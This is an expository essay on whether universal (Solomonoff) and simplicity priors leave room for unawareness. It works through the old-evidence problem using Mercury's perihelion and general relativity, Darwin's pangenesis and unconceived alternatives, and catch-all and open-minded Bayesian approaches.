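# Whether universal and simplicity priors leave any room for unawareness

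## Universal priors and unawareness explained

A universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It gives some positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff, an early American researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed it in a 1964 paper as the basis of a general method for predicting what comes next from what came before, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. It is one of the simplicity priors, which all favour hypotheses with short descriptions but do not all cover every computable hypothesis.

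Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility. A physician in 1700 had never considered that a virus might cause smallpox, and so had not judged it improbable. Probability theory handles doubt well but is much less useful for unawareness, because it starts with a list of possibilities and then assigns probabilities to them.

A universal prior seems to eliminate unawareness, because it includes every computable hypothesis from the start and so leaves an agent nothing to think of later. Whether it actually does depends on how the prior works and on what it takes for an agent to have a hypothesis in mind.

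### Bayesian updating and the weight of zero

Bayesian reasoning starts from a hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses to which an agent gives any weight. Suppose everything the agent observes is a string x of symbols, such as zeros and ones. A hypothesis H assigns a probability H(x) to every possible string. Everyday claims are usually less specific. "All ravens are black" is compatible with many different rules about which birds turn up when, so Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) treat it as a set of complete hypotheses in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

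Before observing anything, the agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(H), and the weights add up to no more than one. The agent's own probability for a string is the weighted sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses in the class. This sum is the mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(x) = Σ w(H) · H(x)

Once the agent has seen x, Bayes's rule turns the old weight of each hypothesis into a new one:

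w(H | x) = w(H) · H(x) / ξ(x)

A coin is either fair (weight 0.9) or two-headed (weight 0.1), and it lands heads five times in a row. The probability of this is 1/32 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives about 0.028 and 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum gives the two-headed coin a new weight of about 78%.

Then the next twenty tosses all land tails. This rules out the two-headed coin and leaves the fair coin with a probability of 100%. But suppose a trickster controls the coin and follows the rule "five heads, then only tails". Under that rule all twenty-five tosses were certain, whereas a fair coin would produce them about once in 34 million attempts. If the agent initially gave the rule a weight of zero, its probability stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. If the agent had initially given it a weight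 of one in a million, its probability would now be about 97%.

The difference between zero weight and a tiny weight matters much more than the difference between a tiny weight and a substantial one. A hypothesis with zero weight adds nothing to the mixture, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that one could just as well drop it from the class.

A prior that looks open-minded can also give a hypothesis zero weight without anyone noticing. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers an agent who knows that some fraction of ravens is black and spreads its prior evenly over every fraction from 0 to 1. An even spread over a continuum gives each single point zero weight, including the point "all of them", and no number of black ravens will raise it. A finite population helps little. After 1,000 black ravens out of a million, the probability that the rest are also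 black is 1,001 in 1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the agent instead puts half its prior on "all of them", the same 1,000 ravens raise the probability of that hypothesis to 1,001/1,002.

### Programs and description length

Solomonoff's remedy was to give every computable hypothesis a prior probability above zero. Understanding how this works requires a notion of a program that does not depend on any particular brand of computer.

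In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine with a tape for memory and a fixed table of rules. It is generally accepted that such machines can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following explicit instructions. Each table defines a different machine, and some tables define a universal machine, which can run every program. When a universal machine is given a code for any other machine, followed by an input for that machine, it produces the output the other machine would have produced. An ordinary laptop would be universal if it had unlimited memory.

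With a universal machine in hand, simplicity becomes something one can count. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. Both take a thousand digits to write out. But the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" is a complete description of the row of 9s, and a program of one short line prints it, while a program that prints the random number has to contain the digits themselves. The length in bits of the shortest program that specifies an object on a fixed universal machine is the object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K. For a hypothesis H, K(H) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. (A different universal machine gives somewhat different lengths, which turns out to matter.)

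The universal prior gives each hypothesis the weight

w(H) = 2^-K(H)

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one gets about one in a million, the weight that kept the trickster's rule above from being excluded. Rathmanner and Hutter read the formula as a compromise between two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data, because no weight is zero, and it also reflects Occam's preference for the simplest one.

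Although there are infinitely many such weights, they add up to no more than one because, by convention, no complete program may be the beginning of another. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of writing one particular program of length ℓ is 2^-ℓ. No two complete programs can come up in the same run of tosses, so their chances cannot sum to more than one.

### The universal mixture, built in two ways

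Put these weights into the mixture and let the sum run over every computable hypothesis. The result is the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^-K(H) · H(x)

To predict the next symbol, the agent divides the mixture's value for the string extended by that symbol by its value for the string so far. The standard class is slightly wider than the computable hypotheses. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, added rules whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, and rules whose probabilities sum to less than one because the program may stop printing. With these included, a program can list the whole class, though no program can compute the mixture's predictions exactly.

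A second construction has no list of hypotheses in it. Feed a universal machine an endless run of fair coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. Most random input produces nothing of interest. But a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^-ℓ, so the answer is

M(x) = Σ 2^-length(p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, without superfluous bits at the end.

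Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors. Every working program for the universal machine consists of a code for a particular machine, followed by an input for it. The chance that the coin flips spell out the code serves as a weight. The chance that the flips after it make that machine print x serves as H(x), since any machine fed with random bits defines a hypothesis about its output. (A machine that copies its input defines the hypothesis of a fair coin.) Multiplying the two chances and adding over all machines gives the weighted sum. For a given machine and the weights 2^-K, the results agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also notes.

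The coin-flip version has an odd consequence for unawareness. It attaches a probability to every computable hypothesis without anybody having formulated a single one.

### What the mixture guarantees

Advocates appeal to the mixture's coverage, but they can also prove that it predicts well. One way to score predictions is log loss. An agent that gave probability p to what then happened loses −log p, with the logarithm in base 2 so that the loss is in bits. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and ten bits if p was 1/1,024. Over a sequence, these losses add up to −log of the probability that the agent gave to the whole sequence in advance.

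Now compare the mixture with any one hypothesis i in the class, which has weight w(i) and gives the sequence probability μᵢ(x). No term in the mixture's sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the single term for i, and the bound on the extra loss follows at once:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

−log ξ(x) − (−log μᵢ(x)) = −log( ξ(x) / μᵢ(x) ) ≤ −log w(i)

That is the entire proof as Sterkenburg (2026) presents it in *Solomonoff Induction*, and it holds on every sequence. It does not require i, or any other hypothesis in the class, to be true.

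If i has weight 2^-10, then −log w(i) is 10, and the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than i in total, however long the sequence is. It could reach that limit by giving probability 1/2 to each of ten outcomes that were certain under i, or by giving probability 1/1,024 to one such outcome.

With the universal weights, the allowance is the description length of i. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the bound in this form and adds that the mixture need not be the best predictor on any particular sequence. For example, on an endless row of zeros, a machine that predicts only zeros incurs no loss, while the mixture incurs a little. If w(i) is zero, −log w(i) is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

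The other guarantee does assume something about the source of the data, namely that a computable rule μ generates it, perhaps with chance involved. Hutter measures the error in each round by the squared Hellinger distance. For each possible next symbol one takes the square root of its probability under ξ and under μ, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Identical predictions are at distance zero. If the next symbol is certain under μ while ξ is split evenly between two symbols, the distance is about 0.59. Summed over all rounds to infinity, the errors obey

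total expected error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. For a μ of 10 bits the total is at most about 6.9, so the errors have to shrink towards zero. For a complicated μ the bound can be nearly useless. Hutter's example is a world that shows the same picture over and over, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The bound then permits something like a million errors, although a sharper one, which takes account of past observations, permits only a handful once the agent has seen the picture.

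Both results concern predictions of the next observation. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the mixture can predict well without first identifying the true hypothesis. This is convenient for forecasting but complicates the question of unawareness, because both guarantees could hold for an agent that never singles out any hypothesis.

### How unawareness differs from doubt

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), a paper on the logic of awareness, defines being aware of a proposition as being able to refer to it or entertain it, whether or not one thinks it is true. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson makes the same distinction between awareness and belief in Bayesian terms, dividing an agent's state of mind into an awareness component, the set of propositions the agent entertains, and a credal component, the agent's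 degree of belief in each of them.

An agent who doubts a proposition assigns it a low credence, whereas a proposition the agent has never considered is missing from the agent's set and has no credence, not even zero. Ruling a proposition out means considering it and assigning it zero. This has the same effect in Bayes's rule as never having considered it, so the arithmetic alone cannot show whether an agent has rejected a proposition or is unaware of it.

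Awareness growth happens when an agent conceives of something it had not conceived of before. In de Canson's example, a person with a wrapped book wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. This person's awareness can grow in three ways.

- Internal growth divides an old possibility into finer ones. It occurs to the person that a book of poems might contain prose poems or poems in verse.
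- Orthogonal growth adds a distinction that cuts across the old ones. The book might be a paperback or a hardback, which makes four possibilities out of two.
- Lateral growth adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. The book might be a collection of short stories.

Internal and orthogonal growth are easy to accommodate. If the person gave poems a probability of 0.3, they can split that 0.3 between prose and verse poems. Lateral growth is harder. If the person gave 0.7 to a novel and 0.3 to poems, they have no probability left for short stories. The usual fix is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Many philosophers object that there is no principled way to set its probability, since nobody knows what it contains. De Canson replies that one can still know a good deal about it. For example, a friend who likes experimental literature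 has probably not wrapped an ordinary novel. That seems right, but a person who can assign a probability to "something else" still has no idea of a short story.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their models of cause and effect, describes an agent who knows that she is unaware of something but cannot tell what it is. If she knew which models she was leaving out, she could just shift a little probability onto them.

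### The completeness claim

A universal prior seems to make that shift of probability in advance, for everything at once. This leads to the completeness claim that the universal class already contains everything an agent could later conceive, so no hypothesis is ever new. Hutter writes that the class "includes all hypotheses (including yet unknown or unnamed ones)", and uses the claim to explain how a Bayesian should treat a theory that arrives after the evidence for it. If the claim is correct, short stories were in the mixture from the start, and what looked like lateral growth was ordinary updating.

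Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "contains" means and whose prior it is. An ideal agent computes with the full universal prior, which no physical device can do. A bounded agent has finite time and memory and can at most approximate that prior, so a defence of the claim that works for the ideal agent may not work for any agent that could exist. For either agent, an apparent case of unawareness raises the following questions.

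- Is the hypothesis in the class? Only hypotheses that a program can compute, or at least approach from below, have positive weight. Anything else has weight zero, with the same result as for the trickster's coin.
- Can the agent compute it? A hypothesis may have its place in the sum while its predictions, or its weight, stay out of reach of any agent with a deadline.
- Does its weight matter? Suppose that K(H) is 1,000 and that H predicts a string of bits perfectly. The guarantee then allows the mixture a loss of 1,000 bits, exactly what an agent would lose by guessing fifty-fifty a thousand times. Over the first thousand observations the guarantee is worth no more than a coin.
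- Can the agent recognize it? A program that predicts the text of the wrapped book, letter by letter, may have no part that corresponds to the idea of a short story. An agent could give that program a high weight and still be unable to answer the question "is it short stories?"
- Can the agent act on it, or value what it describes? The two guarantees cover prediction only. An agent might forecast its observations very well and still not know which options a hypothesis opens up, or whether the things that figure in it are the things the agent cares about.

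## Whether general relativity was a new hypothesis when it explained Mercury's orbit

Mercury travels around the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward slightly with every orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain all of it. Later measurements put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds per century, a little more than a hundredth of a degree.

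Astronomers first tried to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, as they had done for Uranus. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's law, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) points out that anyone who judged theories only by their fit with observations would have given up Newton's law as soon as Uranus strayed. The same explanation failed for Mercury. A planet close to the Sun and heavy enough to cause the anomaly would also have crossed the Sun's face or disturbed other planets, and nobody ever detected either effect.

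In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing movement from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. The theory adds to each orbit an advance (in radians) of

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond, and the 415 orbits in a century bring it to 43. Every quantity in the formula was already known from other measurements, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. He did know what answer he needed, though. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Mercury's anomaly had interested him since early in his search for the theory, and he knew its size by 1913.

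### The puzzle of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour turned this episode into an argument against Bayesians. Call the anomaly E and general relativity H. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) = 1. Whatever is certain remains certain if one also supposes H, so P(E | H) = 1 too. Bayes's rule then gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

On this calculation the explanation of Mercury's orbit did nothing for general relativity, although physicists treated it as strong support.

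*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) rejects the calculation. It holds that a proper analysis compares how probable the anomaly is if general relativity is true with how probable it is if Newton's theory is true. Astronomers' familiarity with the anomaly changes neither probability. That seems right, but the comparison still needs a prior for general relativity, and it is unclear how to choose one after the theory has succeeded. The paper also warns that a theorist may overfit a theory to known evidence and then overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

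Hutter, who uses Mercury as his example, considers taking the prior for general relativity from the belief one would have had in it if nobody had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. It is hard to say much about such a world, particularly if the anomaly helped lead Einstein to the theory.

### Hutter's answer

The universal prior makes the imaginary world unnecessary. The prior of H is 2^-K(H), and K(H) depends only on the theory's content and the programming language. The prior therefore doesn't depend on when somebody thought of the theory or whether they knew E at the time.

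The same formula deals with tailoring. If a theorist gets E out of a theory by writing E into it, the theory's program contains all the information in E, so K(H) is at least about K(E). A theory that yields E from general principles has no such minimum. Hutter calls the tailored theories "cheats", and their extra length lowers their prior without anybody having to investigate the theorist's motives. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of ancient astronomers who added epicycles, circles upon circles, to keep an Earth-centred model in line with observations, until Copernicus published a far more elegant one. (The real history is less tidy. Copernicus used epicycles too, and ellipses came only with Kepler.)

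Adding H to the class does not change the priors of the older theories, since each prior depends only on that theory's own program. If the completeness claim is right, H is already in the class, and Hutter concludes that "at least theoretically" the class never needs updating. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006), where the argument first appeared, Hutter adds that the computable hypotheses include all of today's valid theories of physics. Rathmanner and Hutter also call the class "complete". In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter says that the theory of artificial intelligence he builds on this prior solves all the conceptual problems and that "only" computational ones remain.

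If this is correct, general relativity was not a new hypothesis in 1915. It had always been in the class with a tiny weight, and observations of Mercury had been raising that weight relative to Newton's long before Einstein was born. *Don't choose theories* (2017), a paper on how to evaluate physical theories, likewise holds that the order in which people create theories should not matter. It argues that old evidence would pose no real problem "if we were not limited beings".

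### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that Newton's theory takes 500 bits to describe and general relativity takes 560. These figures leave out the planets' masses and starting positions, which cancel because both theories need them. If a hypothesis is K bits long and gives the record of Mercury's anomaly a probability of 2^-L, its weight after updating is proportional to 2^-(K + L). The hypothesis with the lowest K + L therefore has the most weight, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favor.

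| Hypothesis | Length (K) | Bits lost on Mercury (L) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Newton's theory plus a list of all Mercury's deviations | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Newton's theory plus "add 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury" | 525 | 0 | 525 |
| General relativity | 560 | 0 | 560 |

Including the list of deviations in the hypothesis only moves 300 bits from the description of the data to the description of the hypothesis, so the total stays the same. The total for general relativity is 240 bits shorter. Hutter has this sort of cheat in mind, and the complexity penalty is fully effective against it.

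The single correction of 43 arcseconds is also a cheat, but its penalty is only 25 bits. On these figures it is favored over general relativity by 35 bits, or about 34 billion to one. The penalty for fitting a theory to E cannot exceed the information in E, and a two-digit number contains very little. Astronomers did propose simple corrections. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016, which gives Mercury the right advance.

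General relativity becomes more probable than such a patched theory once it explains several unrelated effects. Suppose that two further effects, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, each require another 25-bit correction to Newton's theory. The patched theory then totals 575 bits, while general relativity stays at 560 and is favored by about 33,000 to one. With other made-up lengths, general relativity would have been favored on Mercury alone. Nobody knows the real lengths, so the universal prior does not clearly reproduce the physicists' verdict of 1915. It does offer a principled way to reach a verdict without using any dates.

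The penalty also depends on whether the evidence is treated as background knowledge or as data to predict. Hutter suggests that an agent could measure description lengths relative to its background knowledge by giving that knowledge to the universal machine as an extra input. If the input included the record of Mercury's orbit, the program with the long list could copy the list from there using only a few bits, and its penalty would almost disappear. The penalty remains if the record is instead data for the theories to predict, which is how Rathmanner and Hutter suggest treating past observations.

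### Adding the theory in 1915

The argument so far has concerned an ideal agent, but Rathmanner and Hutter concede that nobody can compute the full mixture and that a real approximation will probably include only a subset of the class. They say this "is not a problem as the universal prior is unaffected". When a "new" hypothesis comes up (the quotation marks are theirs), the agent assigns it the prior 2^-K(H) and then updates on the evidence as if it had been there from the beginning.

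Imagine an agent in 1900 that has considered only the three Newtonian hypotheses in the table. It puts nearly all its confidence in the one with the 43-arcsecond correction. In 1915 someone tells it about general relativity. The agent gives the theory a weight of 2^-560, checks it against the stored observations, and arrives at exactly the odds it would have reached if it had known the theory since 1900. (No procedure computes K(H) in general, so in practice it would use the shortest description anyone had found.)

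This is a good answer to Glymour. For agents who learn of theories one at a time, it explains how old evidence can support a new theory and why tailored theories deserve less credit. But someone had to tell the agent about general relativity. A physicist in 1900 who knew the formula 2^-K(H) could have used it to assign a prior to any theory under consideration, but it would not have helped them think of curved spacetime. In *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, a thesis on awareness growth, Romanovskiy (2022) takes being aware of a proposition to mean having considered it in the reasoning at hand. In that sense, a bounded agent can apply the rule only after its awareness has grown, so the rule presupposes the growth that the completeness claim was supposed to rule out.

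A defender could reply that the agent doesn't need an Einstein, because it could work through all possible programs in order of length and would eventually reach general relativity. But there are about 4 × 10^168 strings of 560 bits, and no physical device could try more than a negligible fraction of them. *Logical Induction* (2016) constructs an idealised reasoner about mathematical claims. This reasoner does "invent" theories by going through every pattern-detecting method of a certain kind, but by the paper's own account this contributes little to the problem of generating new scientific theories. The paper contrasts a Bayesian who tracks all hypotheses and never has a burst of insight with Einstein, whose difficult work went into inventing the theory.

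### Romanovskiy's dilemma

Romanovskiy describes two ways of understanding a Bayesian agent, each with a problem. If the agent assigns a credence to every possible proposition, including theories nobody has conceived, its awareness cannot grow. Glymour had made the same point ironically: "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". If the agent assigns credences only to some propositions, it can encounter a new one, but its existing credences already add up to one, so the new proposition gets zero. General relativity would have started at zero and stayed there, like the trickster's rule.

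Romanovskiy rejects the first picture because no scientist can assign credences to all possible theories. A norm that requires this cannot guide anyone, and nobody deserves blame for violating it. He argues that even as a standard for ideal agents, the norm requires a kind of foreknowledge, because today's scientists would need to know the contents of tomorrow's theories. This objection is weaker against a universal prior than against Bayesians in general, since listing every program requires unlimited time but no knowledge of the future, and Romanovskiy already allows his agents unlimited logical ability. His objection about guidance still holds, and it matters more for bounded agents.

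That leaves the second picture, in which the agent is in the same position as the person with the wrapped book, who had no probability left for short stories. An agent with universal weights avoids this problem because the weights of the three Newtonian hypotheses add up to far less than one. It can add general relativity at 2^-560 without changing the old weights.

But the unassigned probability, much like a catch-all hypothesis, yields no predictions. Only the hypotheses that the agent has considered contribute to its forecasts, so until 1915 it would have made the same forecasts as an agent who was certain that one of the three Newtonian hypotheses was true. The unassigned probability matters only later, when it makes general relativity easy to add.

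Bayesian updating only shifts weight among hypotheses that the agent already has, so it cannot add a new one. Adding a theory is closer to a procedure that Romanovskiy takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The agent keeps a record of all its evidence, and when a new theory turns up, it sets new priors and runs the whole record through Bayes's rule again. Romanovskiy regards this as a reasonable fallback when no smoother method is available. The universal prior fixes the new theory's prior weight, which the agent would otherwise have to choose by judgement.

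Reassessing old evidence cannot change what the agent has already predicted or done. General relativity implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory predicts if light falls like matter. British astronomers travelled to Brazil and Príncipe to measure the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919. An agent that had considered only Newtonian hypotheses would have had no reason to look for the larger figure, even if it could have assigned a probability to general relativity as soon as someone mentioned it.

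## Darwin's theory of heredity and the alternatives he did not conceive

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a theory of heredity called pangenesis. He supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules. These multiply, collect in the reproductive organs and pass into the offspring, where each can grow into the kind of part it came from. Some stay dormant for a generation or more, which would explain why a child may have a grandparent's nose. Because gemmules come from the parent's body as it is at the time, parents can also pass on changes they acquired during their lives. Darwin thought there was good evidence that this happens. He also wanted the same theory to explain how plants bud and limbs regrow.

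His cousin Francis Galton was enthusiastic and tested the theory on rabbits. If gemmules circulate in the blood, a silver-grey rabbit that receives blood from another breed should sometimes have young with the other breed's markings. Galton performed the transfusions, and the rabbits went on producing silver-greys. (Darwin protested that he had never mentioned blood.)

During the 1870s Galton developed his own theory. Its central notion was the stirp, which he defined, as quoted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, as all the germs in the newly fertilised egg. In this theory, the egg receives nothing more from its parents after fertilisation except nourishment. Only a few of the germs develop into parts of the body. The rest stay latent, and the next generation gets its germs mainly from them. Galton inferred that latent germs exist from the fact that people transmit family peculiarities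 they do not have themselves. He reasoned that people receive everything they inherit through the stirp, so it must hold many more germs than ever develop.

Darwin's theory also had dormant particles, but it explains differently from Galton's why a parent and a child look alike. Under pangenesis, the father's nose sends out the gemmules that build the daughter's nose. Galton thought that both noses grow from the same line of germs and that the father's has no influence on the daughter's, much as two prints from one plate look alike although neither is a copy of the other. In a passage Pearson reproduces, Galton wrote of the "fallacy of reckoning inheritance in the usual way, from parents to offspring". He still allowed that a few acquired changes might be inherited, which Pearson attributes to Darwin's authority. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann rejected even that exception,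 and most biologists eventually followed him.

### Did Darwin reject the idea or never have it?

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Darwin never conceived of inheritance through a common cause. A scientist who has never thought of a theory cannot notice that the evidence supports it. If Darwin had instead considered the idea and rejected it, he would have made an ordinary scientific mistake, of the kind that more evidence can correct.

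Darwin's letters support this reading. When Galton sent him an essay on the new theory in 1875, Darwin replied that it was extremely difficult to understand and that he could only guess at where they disagreed. But one of Darwin's younger collaborators, who had spent more than five years on unsuccessful experiments to test pangenesis, later insisted that Darwin had seen the continuity of the germ line as a logical possibility and had wanted to disprove it by experiment. This testimony dates from after Weismann had made the idea famous, when it was easy to read it back into older conversations. Both accounts may be right, since Darwin could have had a vague thought that the germs might not come from the body and still have been unable to follow a worked-out theory that started from it.

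Stanford sees the episode as part of a pattern in which scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their own day supported well and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably in the same position. This is a problem for inference to the best explanation, which accepts the best of the available explanations, because the true one may not be among them.

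Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, reply that biologists have long known about this danger. Their title alludes to the old demand for "true causes", under which scientists should have evidence that a cause exists apart from its success in explaining things. Nobody had such evidence for gemmules, and Darwin himself called his theory a "provisional hypothesis" in the chapter's title. Richard Dawid and other philosophers suggest that unconceived alternatives may be so few that scientists can often ignore them. If many able people search for rivals to a theory and find none, that is some evidence that few exist, but this argument doesn't help much with heredity in 1868, because hardly anyone had searched. Arguably, the community also did better than Darwin, since Galton had a rival theory within a few years.

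These replies bear on how far scientists should trust their theories, but they do little to change the fact that scientists are unaware of some alternatives. Common-cause heredity surely has computable versions, so it was in the universal class in 1868, just as general relativity was in 1900. But Darwin still would not have thought of common-cause heredity, even if he had held pangenesis very tentatively.

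### The catch-all and its missing numbers

A cautious Bayesian can reserve some probability for theories nobody has proposed. The philosopher Abner Shimony developed this approach in 1970. As *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes it, Shimony's investigator starts with the few hypotheses that people have seriously proposed rather than the widest possible set, adds more as they come up, and groups everything else in a catch-all.

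The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Write τ for the prior probability of the catch-all and x(E) for the probability of the evidence E if the catch-all is true. With pangenesis (H) as the only explicit hypothesis, Bayes's rule gives

P(H | E) = P(H) · H(E) / ( P(H) · H(E) + τ · x(E) )

Suppose that pangenesis and the catch-all each start with a probability of 0.5, and that the failure of Galton's transfusions had a probability of 0.2 under pangenesis. If x(E), the probability of that failure under the catch-all, is 0.9, the probability of pangenesis falls to about 0.18. If x(E) is 0.05, the probability of pangenesis rises to 0.8. So the same result can be strong evidence against pangenesis or for it, depending on how probable the result is under theories nobody has thought of.

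Wesley Salmon made this objection in 1990, when he wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability (quoted in de Canson). He proposed comparing only the explicit hypotheses with one another. If pangenesis has one explicit rival, the odds between them don't involve τ or x(E). However, a scientist using this method could find that pangenesis is five times as probable as its rival without being able to say whether it is probable.

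John Earman, another philosopher of science, worried that new theories could eventually start with priors so low that they had hardly any chance. A new theory's prior has to come out of the catch-all, which Earman called "shaving off". If each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets less than a thousandth of the original reserve. Earman also saw a risk of counting evidence twice. Theorists usually design a theory around known evidence and may have that evidence in mind when choosing its prior. Updating the theory on the same evidence then credits it again.

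Universal weights depend only on a theory's length, so proposing a theory late does not lower its prior, and a theorist's enthusiasm about the fit cannot raise it. This deals with Earman's first worry and part of the second.

### Open-minded Bayesianism and its lost guarantee

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism, which keeps the catch-all but assigns no numbers to its prior τ or its likelihood x. In the "vocal" version, τ and x stay in every formula as symbols. In the "silent" version, the agent calculates everything on the assumption that one of its explicit hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it some probability and scales down the others in proportion. A hybrid version calculates silently but takes each new hypothesis's prior out of τ. Romanovskiy argues that any workable catch-all must lack a definite prior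 and likelihood, so he prefers this proposal to its competitors, though he finds no good argument that an agent must always include a catch-all.

Sterkenburg and de Heide are less comfortable with the symbols. τ limits how much probability new hypotheses can receive only if it has a definite value, even one the agent doesn't know. This matters because they set out to check whether an open-minded agent still converges on the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

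An ordinary Bayesian's forecasts approach the true ones with probability one if the true hypothesis had some weight from the start. An open-minded agent has the same guarantee if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but can lose that guarantee if they keep coming. This holds even for the hybrid version with a definite τ.

De Heide's *Bayesian learning* (2021) sets out the counterexample in full, using new hypotheses that overfit the past data. Suppose a coin is fair and an agent gives the true hypothesis, "fair coin", a prior of one half. After twenty tosses, somebody proposes the hypothesis "exactly these twenty results, and then a 90% chance of heads". The agent gives it a prior of only one in a thousand, but it assigns the twenty results a probability of 1, whereas "fair coin" assigns them about one in a million. After updating, the agent favors the new hypothesis by about 2,100 to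 one and expects heads with a probability close to 90%. Further tosses lower the new hypothesis's probability, but after a long enough wait somebody proposes another of the same kind. Even if the agent halves the prior it gives each new hypothesis, its forecasts will still go wrong infinitely often.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this with what they call a forward-looking agent. They borrow a method from online learning for combining the predictions of many forecasters, some of whom join late. The agent acts as though a new hypothesis had given past observations the same probability that the agent gave them, so the hypothesis enters with a posterior equal to its prior. As long as all these priors are drawn from one limited reserve of probability, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities. It is an open question whether its forecasts about the distant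 future also converge.

The repair is elegant, but it prevents evidence that was known before a theory was proposed from supporting that theory. Mercury's orbit would not have supported general relativity, and family traits that skip a generation would not have supported Galton's theory.

Universal weights would stop new hypotheses from winning by overfitting, without requiring the agent to discount old evidence. In the example, the agent chose the new hypothesis's prior after seeing the tosses. It would have given the same prior, a thousandth, to a hypothesis built around any of the million or so possible sequences, and those priors would add up to more than a thousand. An agent with universal weights has to divide a total of one among all the hypotheses in advance. As with the list of Mercury's deviations, writing twenty random tosses into a hypothesis typically lowers its prior weight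 by about the same factor as it improves the fit.

### The universal prior as a catch-all

The universal prior can also fill in the two symbols that Wenmackers and Romeijn left blank. Let the catch-all consist of every hypothesis in the universal class that nobody has proposed. Its contribution to the probability of the evidence is whatever remains of the universal mixture ξ after one subtracts the explicit hypotheses:

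τ · x(E) = ξ(E) − Σ w(Hᵢ) · Hᵢ(E)

This is a catch-all with definite content, weight and predictions. It assigns a probability to Galton's result on the assumption that some unproposed theory is true. Salmon's objection, that there is no fact to base such a probability on, does not apply.

If pangenesis takes 500 bits to describe (an invented figure), its prior is 2^-500, and almost all the remaining probability goes to the catch-all of unproposed programs. Wenmackers and Romeijn similarly suggest that all the explicit hypotheses together might have only an infinitesimal share. The evidence then eliminates most of the short programs, and pangenesis might end up with a posterior probability of 90% or one in a billion, depending on how well the unproposed programs fit the evidence.

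Finding out which requires the value of ξ(E), which no program can compute. One can approximate it from below by running more and more programs and adding up the contributions of those that reproduce the evidence. For a given weight of pangenesis, each new contribution can only lower the theory's probability, and one cannot tell how much the remaining programs will add. The search would also not amount to thinking of alternatives, because even if it reached programs as long as a biological theory, their code would not be labelled with descriptions such as "heredity by common cause".

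Only the comparison between theories that people have written down remains computable, and this comparison is just what Salmon recommended. A bounded agent with universal weights improves on Salmon's investigator because it has a rule for assigning priors to new theories, but it is no better able than the investigator to tell how probable its theories are overall.

### Awareness growth as finer discernment

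De Canson thinks critics of the catch-all have given up on it too soon, because one can know a good deal about it without knowing what it contains. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably be confident that today's will fail too, without knowing what will replace them. One can also fully understand two theories and have no idea which is more probable.

On this view, Stanford's induction suggests that the catch-all has a high probability. That helps with estimating τ but much less with x(E), because a long record of failed theories does not indicate whether the unknown theory of heredity would make silver-grey rabbits breed true after a transfusion.

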